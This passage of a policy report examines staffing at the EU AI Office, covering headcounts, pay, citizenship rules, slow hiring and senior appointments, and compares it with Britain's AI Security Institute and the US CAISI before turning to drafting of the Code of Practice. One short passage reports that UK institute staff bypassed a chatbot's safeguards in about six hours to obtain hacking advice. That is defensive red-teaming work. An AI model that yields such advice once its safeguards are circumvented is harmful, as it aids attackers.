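Two of these counts describe the same unit at nearly the same time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lower one. Some people may have left between the two counts, or one count may include trainees, vacant posts or experts on loan from national governments. The difference matters little, because both counts put the unit at around 40. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published in September by the Czech site AI Founders, makes a more serious mistake. It treats the 36 as everyone who enforces the Act at EU level, which leaves out the Regulation and Compliance unit, which also works on enforcement.

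McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would "begin monitoring AI companies", but does not say whether any of them had signed a contract. The number is very close to the roughly 40 contract posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that was open at the time. If these are the same posts, the announcement described planned hires, none of whom would arrive before 2027. The 38 could also be part of the 53. Adding up all three figures would probably count some posts twice.

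According to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the Office wanted the 53 staff to help it centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox. These tasks are separate from supervising frontier models, and are largely the work on AI systems that the Omnibus later gave to the Office. Even if the Commission filled all 53 posts, the team that tests frontier models might not grow.

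The 40 or so contract posts are for enforcing the Act, in the safety unit and in Regulation and Compliance. But they depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the European Commission reserves the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment" depending on the outcome. The Act's new entitlement to adequate resources carries the same condition. The posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The call gives no breakdown, but an even split would produce only about ten technology specialists.

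Transformer cites a Centre for Future Generations figure of €46.5 million for the Office's funding, less than half of what the British institute started with.

### How the Commission hires a specialist

The Office hires most of its technologists as contract agents, who are Commission employees on fixed-term contracts. Candidates first register in the database of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), the EU's central recruitment service, and then fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, the department searches the forms for the "best matches" and may invite them to an interview, a computer-based multiple-choice test called CAST, or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer.

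Candidates must be citizens of an EU country. They need thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. Most Europeans who work in AI can easily meet the language rule, because English counts as one of the two. The citizenship rule is much more restrictive, excluding British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers, even those who have worked at European universities for years.

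EU law allows the institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions. The Commission pointed to this in 2023 when it defended appointing an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. Scott Morton withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Kroet recalls the affair to explain why the Commission preferred a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The obstacle to hiring non-EU citizens at the senior level seems to be more political than legal.

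Pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities, reported by Transformer, also slows hiring by further shrinking the pool for each post. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule demands this and suspected "an implicit political desire" for varied perspectives. It is hard to challenge an unwritten rule or measure its effect. The effect is probably greatest in small fields. If only a handful of Europeans can do a certain kind of test, and several come from the same country, the Office may have to pass over one of its best candidates to keep the balance.

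Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent would be "very small" even if the Office could hire more people. Many European AI researchers move to the United States for higher pay, and those who stay in Europe tend to prefer cities with an AI industry, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. Brussels does not have one, so a researcher who moves there for the Office, perhaps with a partner who also works in AI, has few other employers to turn to if the job ends.

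The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six. If the specialists from the 2024 rounds have the same kind of contract, the first of them will reach the limit in 2030, and the Office will have to replace its most experienced testers. Some turnover keeps the Office's knowledge current, but the limit also applies to specialists who are up to date, and when they leave, the Office loses what they have learned about particular companies and about building a case that will stand up in court.

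The law classes this kind of employment as "auxiliary tasks", a strange description of work that includes building benchmarks, testing models and investigating companies. Although the Omnibus's preamble asks for permanent technical staff, all the posts in the July 2026 call are temporary.

In other respects the 2026 call is a clear improvement on the first one. In 2024 the Commission asked for people with a technical degree and some experience. The 2026 call listed ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who can protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, study its inner workings, estimate future capabilities or design experiments on its social effects, and writing such a list takes some expertise. The technologists would still share case teams with the legal officers, so the job description matches the argument for embedded staff quite closely.

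### Pay

EU institutions pay contract agents according to fixed grades. The March 2024 notice on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave three examples of net pay, all for a person who moves to Brussels and lives with a partner. The yearly figures below are twelve times the monthly ones.

| Example | Net pay per month | Net pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' experience, no children | €4,180 | €50,160 |
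| More than five years' experience, no children | €4,670 | €56,040 |
| More than five years' experience, two children under six | €6,170 | €74,040 |

In the pay examples, going from two years' experience to more than five adds €490 a month, while having two small children adds €1,500. That is odd for a job market like this one. The system supports families well, but it pays someone who has tested several generations of models little more than a beginner.

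The July 2026 call names the pay categories but gives no amounts. The closest available update is from Transformer, which found salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 (about €46,000 to €101,000 at the article's exchange rate) in the Office's 2025 job postings. EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries.

Transformer reports that pay packages for technical staff at the leading AI companies run to seven figures, and that some reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The specialist in the first example takes home the equivalent of about $59,000 a year. An engineer who earns $1 million and pays half in tax keeps more than eight times as much. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI.

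No public body could match that pay, so comparing the Office with OpenAI is a little unfair. The Office mainly competes for staff with universities, nonprofits and other governments, and Transformer describes the Office's pay as decent by academic standards. The British institute is the hardest of these rivals to compete with, since it can pay more than the ordinary civil service and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. More flexible grades for a few senior specialists would help the Office compete with the institute, but would not attract someone whose main concern is salary.

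The Office can offer influence instead. The 2024 notice promised "real regulatory enforcement powers not dependent on the grace of private corporations", unlike the powers of institutes that test models only when companies let them. This seems to have persuaded some people to join. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the American research organisation RAND, was the safety unit's first staff member. Simon Möller joined the Office from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute.

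These hires show that some good people will work for the Commission, contrary to the simplest version of the complaint. They came from a developer, a university and another government's testing team, which is about the mix a regulator would want. At least two people moved in the other direction in 2025, leaving the AI Office for the British institute, according to LinkedIn profiles that Transformer checked. Two departures to the same employer are worrying for a specialist team of a few dozen, but they are not an exodus.

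### How long a hire takes

Applications for the first round closed on 27 March 2024, and the notice said that interviews would probably run from late spring to autumn. A candidate interviewed in June might have started in the summer, but one interviewed in October is unlikely to have started much before the end of the year, about nine months after applying.

The technology changed a good deal over those months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. No applicant in March could have mentioned experience with reasoning models, since no company had released one. The release affected the work the Office was hiring for, because the Act's threshold does not cover the computation a model uses to reason before answering. A recruit who started in December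 would have arrived in the same month that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than earlier models on the ARC puzzles.

The next round may take longer. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for posts that the Commission expects to fill during 2027, so the wait from the deadline to the first day at work could range from about four months to more than fifteen. At the pace METR measured, AI agents would be able to complete tasks about one and a half times as long after the shorter wait, and more than four times as long after the longer one.

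Slow hiring hurts the AI Office because posts stay vacant and good candidates drop out. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some applicants had taken other jobs while the Commission was still processing their applications. Candidates with the most offers are the most likely to do this. Uuk's organisation is a donor to Transformer's publisher, but his claim is plausible given the Commission's own timetable. The delay does not make recruits' knowledge out of date, because they work in other jobs while they wait, often with the newest models.

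Slow hiring looks like the easiest obstacle to remove. Raising pay requires money and a change to the grades, and training more Europeans in the right skills will take years. To hire faster, the Commission mostly needs to hold interviews soon after a call and have funded posts ready when the interviews end. Having the posts ready is the harder part as long as they depend on each year's budget.

### The two senior posts

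In June 2024 the Commission named the heads of four of the Office's five units. Several were familiar figures, including Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in the same department and took over the regulation unit. The Commission had yet to fill the two posts for which it most needed scientific knowledge, head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser. It did not expect to announce these appointments until the summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). It filled one post in December 2025 and the other around August 2026.

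The first person rumored to head the safety unit was Dragoș Tudorache, a politician who had been one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act and knew the law well. In June 2024 Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), relying on the French outlet Contexte, reported that he would take the job. He did not, and the unit had no permanent head for another year and a half.

News emerged on 19 December 2025 that the post would go to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). This was a policy appointment, and critics who had hoped for a leading AI researcher could fairly be disappointed. But the choice has some logic, because the head of a Commission unit spends much of the day on budgets, procedures and dealing with superiors. A brilliant scientist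 new to Brussels might have struggled to get a case through the hierarchy. The arrangement works only if a scientist with real authority works alongside the unit head, and in December 2025 the Office still had no lead scientific adviser.

MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the search had begun inside the Commission. Petropoulos and Reddel objected, arguing that the adviser would strongly influence whom else the Office hired and that the Office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified leader. They wrote that if the Commission's rules did exclude external candidates, the Office might have to limit itself to regulation and leave promoting AI to a new European research institution.

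The Commission advertised the post to outsiders in November and December 2024. The adviser was to work with the safety unit, mainly on testing models. An official told Kroet that "dozens of applications" had arrived, but by May 2025 the Commission had not chosen anyone. The number of applicants suggests that pay alone cannot explain the delay, although it does not show how many were suitable. The preference for a European presumably ruled some of them out.

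The job eventually went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to the start of enforcement, roughly 20 months after the application deadline. The Commission had already named Abate to the Act's scientific panel in June 2026, and ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, lists him as representing Italy on the panel. He therefore came from outside the Commission and had a British employer, but still met the preference for a European.

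Abate works on verification and control, the study of how to establish that a system stays within set limits even when its behaviour is partly random. The field is related to language model testing, which allows far fewer firm guarantees. This background should be good preparation for judging how much a company's test results prove. It gives less insight into how frontier developers train their models, which the Office has to learn from other staff or from the companies.

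Petropoulos and Reddel were right about the internal search, since the Commission chose an external scientist. Their prediction about recruitment holds up less well, because the safety unit grew to around 40 people before the adviser arrived, and most of its early hires joined when it had no head either. The harm from the vacancies is harder to see from outside. Both posts were vacant throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice, and the Office had no adviser during the first year of the providers' duties. Junior specialists can find a flaw in a company's report during such a period, but they have nobody of scientific standing to take it to the director or the commissioner.

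### The calls for more staff

Voss made the best-known demand in December 2024, calling for more than 200 people by the end of 2025 across the two units that supervise and enforce the Act (Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety). The number came from a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for which Virkkunen had promised an enforcement team of 200 by the same date. Voss also pointed out that the British institute already had several times as many people working on advanced AI, although it had no law to enforce.

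The Office fell far short of this. Its safety unit had around 40 people in mid-2026. If Regulation and Compliance had been the same size, the two units would have had about 80 people in total.

In September 2026, a month after enforcement began, eight think tanks working on AI safety and dozens of experts renewed the demand in an open letter to the Commission. According to AI Founders, they asked it to increase staff to 160 by 2030. The whole Office already had more than 140 people, so the 160 must refer to the enforcement team, which AI Founders puts at 36 and which would have to more than quadruple.

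That team would need to grow by roughly 30 to 37 people a year to get from 36 to 160, depending on whether "by 2030" means the end or the beginning of that year. The entire Office grew by about 40 people a year between May 2024 and mid-2026. The target is therefore feasible only if nearly all new posts go to enforcement. The Office would also have to replace the contract agents who reach their six-year limit around the same time.

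Stein and colleagues' figure of up to a dozen auditors per threat allows a rough estimate of how many people the work requires, which neither the comparison with the Digital Services Act nor a round target for 2030 provides. The July 2026 call names four main risk areas: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A full examination of one model could therefore take up to 48 people, more than the whole safety unit, and examining three models at once could take up to 144.

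That is an upper limit, because few cases will involve every risk at full depth and contractors can do part of the testing. Still, developers often release major models within weeks of each other, and a unit of about 40 would have to choose which to examine closely. AI Founders expects a unit of this size to enforce selectively and depend on complaints. Selective enforcement could work reasonably well for frontier models, because only a few companies make them and the Office knows who they are. It is riskier when two serious incidents happen in the same month.

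The Commission has responded with smaller steps. In the mid-2026 reply that Pisonero Hernández reported, Virkkunen gave the staff numbers and said the Office could also draw on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and on the cybersecurity unit of its own department. The announcement of 38 more people followed within weeks. If they all join, the Office will have about 180 people, including those who fund research and promote AI. The two enforcement units would probably still have far fewer than the 200 people Voss wanted for 2025.

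### Proposals to reform EU recruitment

Most of these obstacles come from rules that apply to the whole Commission, so the AI Office cannot remove them alone. The Commission is reviewing its administration for the first time in about 25 years. A group of nine outside experts, chaired by former Commission secretary-general Catherine Day, published its advice on 26 October 2026. The Commission describes the group as an "external sounding board" and is free to ignore its nine recommendations.

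The proposal most relevant to the AI Office is to open senior posts to outsiders, which Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026) lists among the group's main ideas. It addresses the Commission's habit of considering internal candidates first, which slowed its search for an adviser. The group also wants fewer EU agencies. If the Commission agrees, the separate AI agency the European Parliament once requested becomes even less likely, and the Office will have to solve its staffing problems within the ordinary civil service.

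The group's recommendations on AI concern how officials use it themselves, so they have limited relevance to the AI Office. They include a Chief AI Officer for the Commission and an AI officer in each department, with responsibilities settled by mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). Two or three departments would also try out AI tools for internal work without the usual procurement timelines. The recommendations could make recruiting harder for the AI Office, since every department would be looking for people who understand AI. However, an AI officer who introduces software needs different skills from someone who tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

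The report's finding that the Commission's culture penalises failed experiments more than inaction does apply to recruitment. Officials take a personal risk when they appoint an unconventional candidate, as the Scott Morton affair showed, but usually not when they leave a post vacant for another six months. This is consistent with the long search for an adviser, though it doesn't prove that caution caused the delay.

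The review can change pay, contract lengths or the citizenship rule only if it reopens the EU's staff law. Staff representatives hope it will not. In November 2025 the union Renouveau Démocratie (2025) noted an oral assurance from the Commission's personnel department that there would be no further reform of the Staff Regulations, but complained that it had no written guarantee. The union was also alarmed by press comments attributed to Day that questioned the permanence of the civil service, which it regards as a safeguard of independence.

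The AI Office's supporters should take seriously the union's point that an official with a permanent post can annoy a large company, or a commissioner, at less personal risk than a contract agent waiting for an extension. But if the Commission keeps its assurance, the fixed grades and the six-year limit will remain after the review. The Office can still gain from quicker procedures and from opening senior posts more to outsiders.

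Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for budget and administration, is to present the Commission's own conclusions by the end of 2026. He had not yet done so in November, according to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*. Applications for the 2027 posts had closed about two months earlier, under the existing rules.

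## How Britain and the United States staffed their AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier AI. It recruits from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office, and within two years it had about 90 technical staff. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the British science department and does not enforce any law.

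Britain's institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute therefore had a prime minister's backing from the start, and it has continued under a new governing party since he left office.

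### Money and pay

Transformer reports that the institute began with £100 million. By mid-2026 it had £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Computing power helps with recruitment as well as research, and the institute's job advertisements list it among the benefits. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. Spread over four years, that would raise the annual budget by about 45%.

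The AI Security Institute pays technical staff a base salary close to an ordinary civil service grade, plus a "technical allowance". Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
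| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds between about 60% and 100% to the base salary. The AI Security Institute advertised a non-technical post in London at Grade 7, a middle-management grade, for £58,040 to £64,995. A level 5 specialist's base salary falls within that range, but the allowance brings total pay well above it. The government pays its 28.97% pension contribution on the base alone, which keeps the cost down. The arrangement also leaves the grades unchanged, so it probably met less resistance than a new pay scale would have.

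The gap with Brussels is smaller than these figures suggest, because EU staff pay little tax. Someone on £110,000 keeps roughly £72,000 (about €83,000) after income tax and national insurance. That is about one and a half times the €56,040 that the AI Office's 2024 notice gave for a specialist with more than five years' experience and no children. Like the AI Office, the institute cannot match the AI companies' pay. The New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down packages worth millions for what some of them called a government "tour of duty".

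### Hiring outside the ordinary procedure

British law requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition, but allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates its recruitment, to make exceptions. In 2024 Britain's AI institute asked the Commission for help. The institute's candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

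The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, responded with a pilot of "class approvals". Under these, a department obtains permission for a type of appointment before it knows whom it will hire, and need not ask again for each person, according to the Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the exception. The Commission was satisfied, expanded the pilot and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* says such exceptions are needed because the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in AI.

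The pilot played a limited part in staffing the institute. It covered only a small number of people at first, and it began after the institute had made several of its best-known appointments. Exceptions are also temporary. For all but the most senior grades, departments can initially approve them for up to two years, according to a letter from the Civil Service Commission (2024). Contract agents in Brussels may have more job security, since they can stay for six years.

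The institute takes more than a week to fill a post like the one in the August advertisement, which required a take-home exercise and four interviews. But it reviewed applications as they arrived, so early applicants did not have to wait for a deadline. The exercise also tested a sample of the work, which should reveal more about a specialist than the Commission's multiple-choice test.

### Nationality and early hires

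The AI Security Institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Xander Davies, who leads an institute team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American and could not apply for one of the AI Office's contract posts.

Security vetting limits this openness somewhat. According to the institute's careers page, the common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the requirement in the August 2026 advertisement is five. A researcher who arrives from Toronto may therefore have to wait before doing the most sensitive work. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic (AI Security Institute, *Our fourth progress report*).

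The British institute's first appointments were unusually strong. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and became chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led a governance team at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. Petropoulos and Reddel report that within three months of its founding the institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, and that it treated such hiring as a measure of its own performance. The AI Office, by contrast, hired its junior specialists before their scientific leader.

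Recruiting from industry created conflicts of interest, including a large one for the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth. Hogarth, a technology investor, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few candidates would give up gains on that scale, but a rule requiring them to sell their stakes is at least clear.

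### How many people, and how many stay

In August 2025 the AI Security Institute said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the institute's advertisement for its top management post. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, probably counting only the technical team.

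The institute either reduced its support staff in those ten months or changed how it counts staff. Its technical team grew slightly and is more than twice the size of the AI Office's entire safety unit. Yet about half of the institute's staff work in policy, operations or management, even though it exists to do research and does not prosecute anyone.

These totals are poor evidence on retention, because a team of 100 could report the same headcount whether it had kept nearly everyone or replaced a third of its members in a year. The departures that became public were mostly of prominent people. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for work on auditing algorithms, was an early one. techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* noted her departure alongside the arrival of Irving and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

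The leadership has also changed often. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was still interim director in May 2026. Leung became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

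According to the June advertisement, a chief research officer and a director were to run the institute as equals. The chief research officer would be responsible for science and the director for policy, national security and operations, so neither needed both sets of skills. This arrangement is relevant to the AI Office's long search for leaders.

### What the staff can do

Britain's institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT. One of its harder exercises is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. Running such tests gives the staff the practice they need to judge a developer's own report.

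Another team tests the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Davies and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. They told the company, which tried to fix the weakness and reported back. The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

The institute differs most strikingly from a regulator in its speed. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, although it had access only as a favour. Its warnings also reach the top of government quickly. In late November 2026 it briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham by letter on the growing risks, including the prospect of AI that improves itself with little human involvement. Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee the same day that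 humans must keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### What it cannot do

Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute. The institute cannot keep a product off the market, fine a developer or force one to hand over a model. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and nothing obliges a company to act when the institute considers its model more dangerous than the company does.

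In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the companies restored access after 17 days, which is long enough for a company to announce and release a model. The companies also decide how much to reveal. The institute advertises privileged access to their "development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

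The British government is now seeking legal powers. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that the government was planning changes to legislation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that it then proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November. Britain is adding these powers three years after hiring its experts, while the EU is still hiring experts to use the powers it wrote first.

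### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the Commerce Department. Within months, it had also hired a well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety. He had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that it was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for CAISI: adoption of American AI at home, its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.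 CAISI nevertheless continued to test frontier models.

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, which would put CAISI at no more than about 65 people. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the tasks the administration's AI plan gives CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration requested $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to budget slides from NIST (2026).

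CAISI's main problem is White House intervention rather than money. Christiano was still there in mid-2026, and Transformer describes the staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Reports of this prompted the Office of Senator Budd (2026) to write to two senior White House officials.

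CAISI also appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration restricted it, with little effect on the decision. Treasury officials, White House staff and business leaders had more say. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is close to a pure case of a public body with expertise but without political support, since its few excellent specialists could notice and understand a problem but nobody had to listen to them.

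### The federal hiring drive

A wider American recruitment effort shows how quickly a government can lose specialists. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began an "AI talent surge" across federal agencies, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The next month the administration told agencies to dismiss many employees still on probation.

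Probation in the federal service usually lasts one or two years, so many of the surge's recruits were vulnerable to the cuts. It is unclear how many lost their jobs. Still, cuts that start with the newest staff fall hardest on a field where nearly all the staff are new. In December 2025 the same administration announced another drive, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

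The AI Office is safer from this kind of reversal because no single national election can empty it of staff, and its budget and staff law change slowly. That slowness protects the people it has already hired, though it also makes the Office lose candidates.

### What the EU could copy

The selection process is the part of the British approach that the EU could copy most easily, because the Commission controls much of its own procedure. The Commission could keep applications open all year, replace the multiple-choice test with a real work task, and approve a batch of funded technical posts before it knows who will fill them. It could also give the lead scientific adviser equal standing with the head of the safety unit, as the British institute did with its two leaders. None of these changes would cost much.

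The EU can legally open technical posts to non-Europeans under certain conditions, but doing so is politically difficult, as the Scott Morton affair showed. A pay allowance for technical staff would be even harder to introduce, because pay grades are part of the EU's staff law. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree to an exception for one profession, and other departments would soon ask for their own.

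A bigger budget depends on the same two institutions, although companies could pay part of it. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, and the EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Fees would make the Office's hiring less dependent on each year's budget negotiations.

The British institute's location gives it a recruiting advantage that staff rules cannot reproduce. Siddhi Pal told Transformer that sought-after specialists who stay in Europe choose five cities, two of which, London and Cambridge, are in Britain. This is one researcher's judgement rather than a count. Someone who leaves Google DeepMind for the British institute can later return to industry without ever moving home. A European living in London would have to leave Britain to join the AI Office.

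The Office could reduce this disadvantage by placing some of its testers in Paris or Amsterdam. The British institute offers space in six cities besides London. But those testers would be far from the lawyers and policy officers in Brussels, which weakens the main argument for having scientists on staff. A testing group in Paris that visited Brussels every week might be a tolerable compromise.

Other British strengths come from being a single state. The institute recruits from the intelligence services and works with the national cybersecurity centre, and the British government can vet its staff. Leung advised the prime minister while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. The Commission has no intelligence service. A warning from one of its specialists passes through a unit head, a director and a commissioner before it reaches the president, and the president cannot commit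 the 27 member governments.

The British institute benefits from having no enforcement duties. Its staff can spend nearly all their time on advanced models, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute pointed out to Transformer, and many of them can publish their work. Companies also risk less by showing the institute a weakness. Showing the same weakness to the AI Office may give it evidence for a fine, so a developer's lawyers will want to read everything first. The British tests are so fast because companies are frank with the institute, and some of that frankness would disappear if it became a regulator. The new bill may test this prediction.

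But the Office has a stronger position when cooperation fails. Once a model is on the European market, a request from the White House would not remove its developer's duty to answer the Commission. Before release, the Office depends on goodwill nearly as much as the British institute does.

On 30 November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The AI Office could benefit from the institute's methods straight away, since its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. Findings about particular models may be harder to share, because companies give the institute access voluntarily and might object if the results went to an authority that can fine them.

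## Writing the Code of Practice with outside scientists

The AI Office asked outside scientists to write the Code of Practice, a quicker way to bring in technical knowledge than hiring specialists. The Office's two senior technical posts were still vacant at the time. The Code was the EU's first large attempt to turn current AI research into rules within months.

The AI Act needs a code because its requirements are general. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, does not specify which tests a model must pass or how much risk is too much. If legislators had written a pass mark into the Act, changing it would have required a new law. So they left the detail to a code, which providers can follow until the EU publishes harmonised standards, the formal technical standards for the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

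Signing is voluntary, but interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the Code matters more than earlier international pledges on AI safety because it is connected to the Act. It is less clear how much legal protection the Code gives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a presumption that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker and does not treat adherence as conclusive evidence of compliance.

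### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and held the opening meeting on 30 September. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it technically, and how companies should govern it. The Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups. After each draft, participants could comment in a meeting or send written comments within two weeks, according to the European Commission.

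IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that the first draft came out on 14 November 2024, 45 days after the opening meeting, and went to around 1,000 stakeholders for discussion. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the next two drafts to December 2024 and March 2025. By the end, the European Commission had counted more than 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. Thirteen experts led the drafting, so there were more than 120 submissions per expert.

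Nine of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on model evaluations; and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that one vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, co-founded the British AI institute and that another, Alexander Zacherl, joined it very early. The EU thus got some of the expertise that Britain had recruited, and it did not have to match British pay.

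The experts missed their May 2025 deadline. The AI Office had planned to finish the Code in April, but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. That left companies little time to prepare. To compensate, the Commission promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

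The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained preliminary "key performance indicators", some of them quantitative, to show whether a company was meeting each measure. The final safety chapter has no such indicators. Numbers would have gone out of date, and the experts had warned that the indicators were provisional. But an official can check a number without much technical knowledge, whereas it takes a specialist to decide whether a company's safeguards are "appropriate", the word the final text uses instead.

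### Who signed

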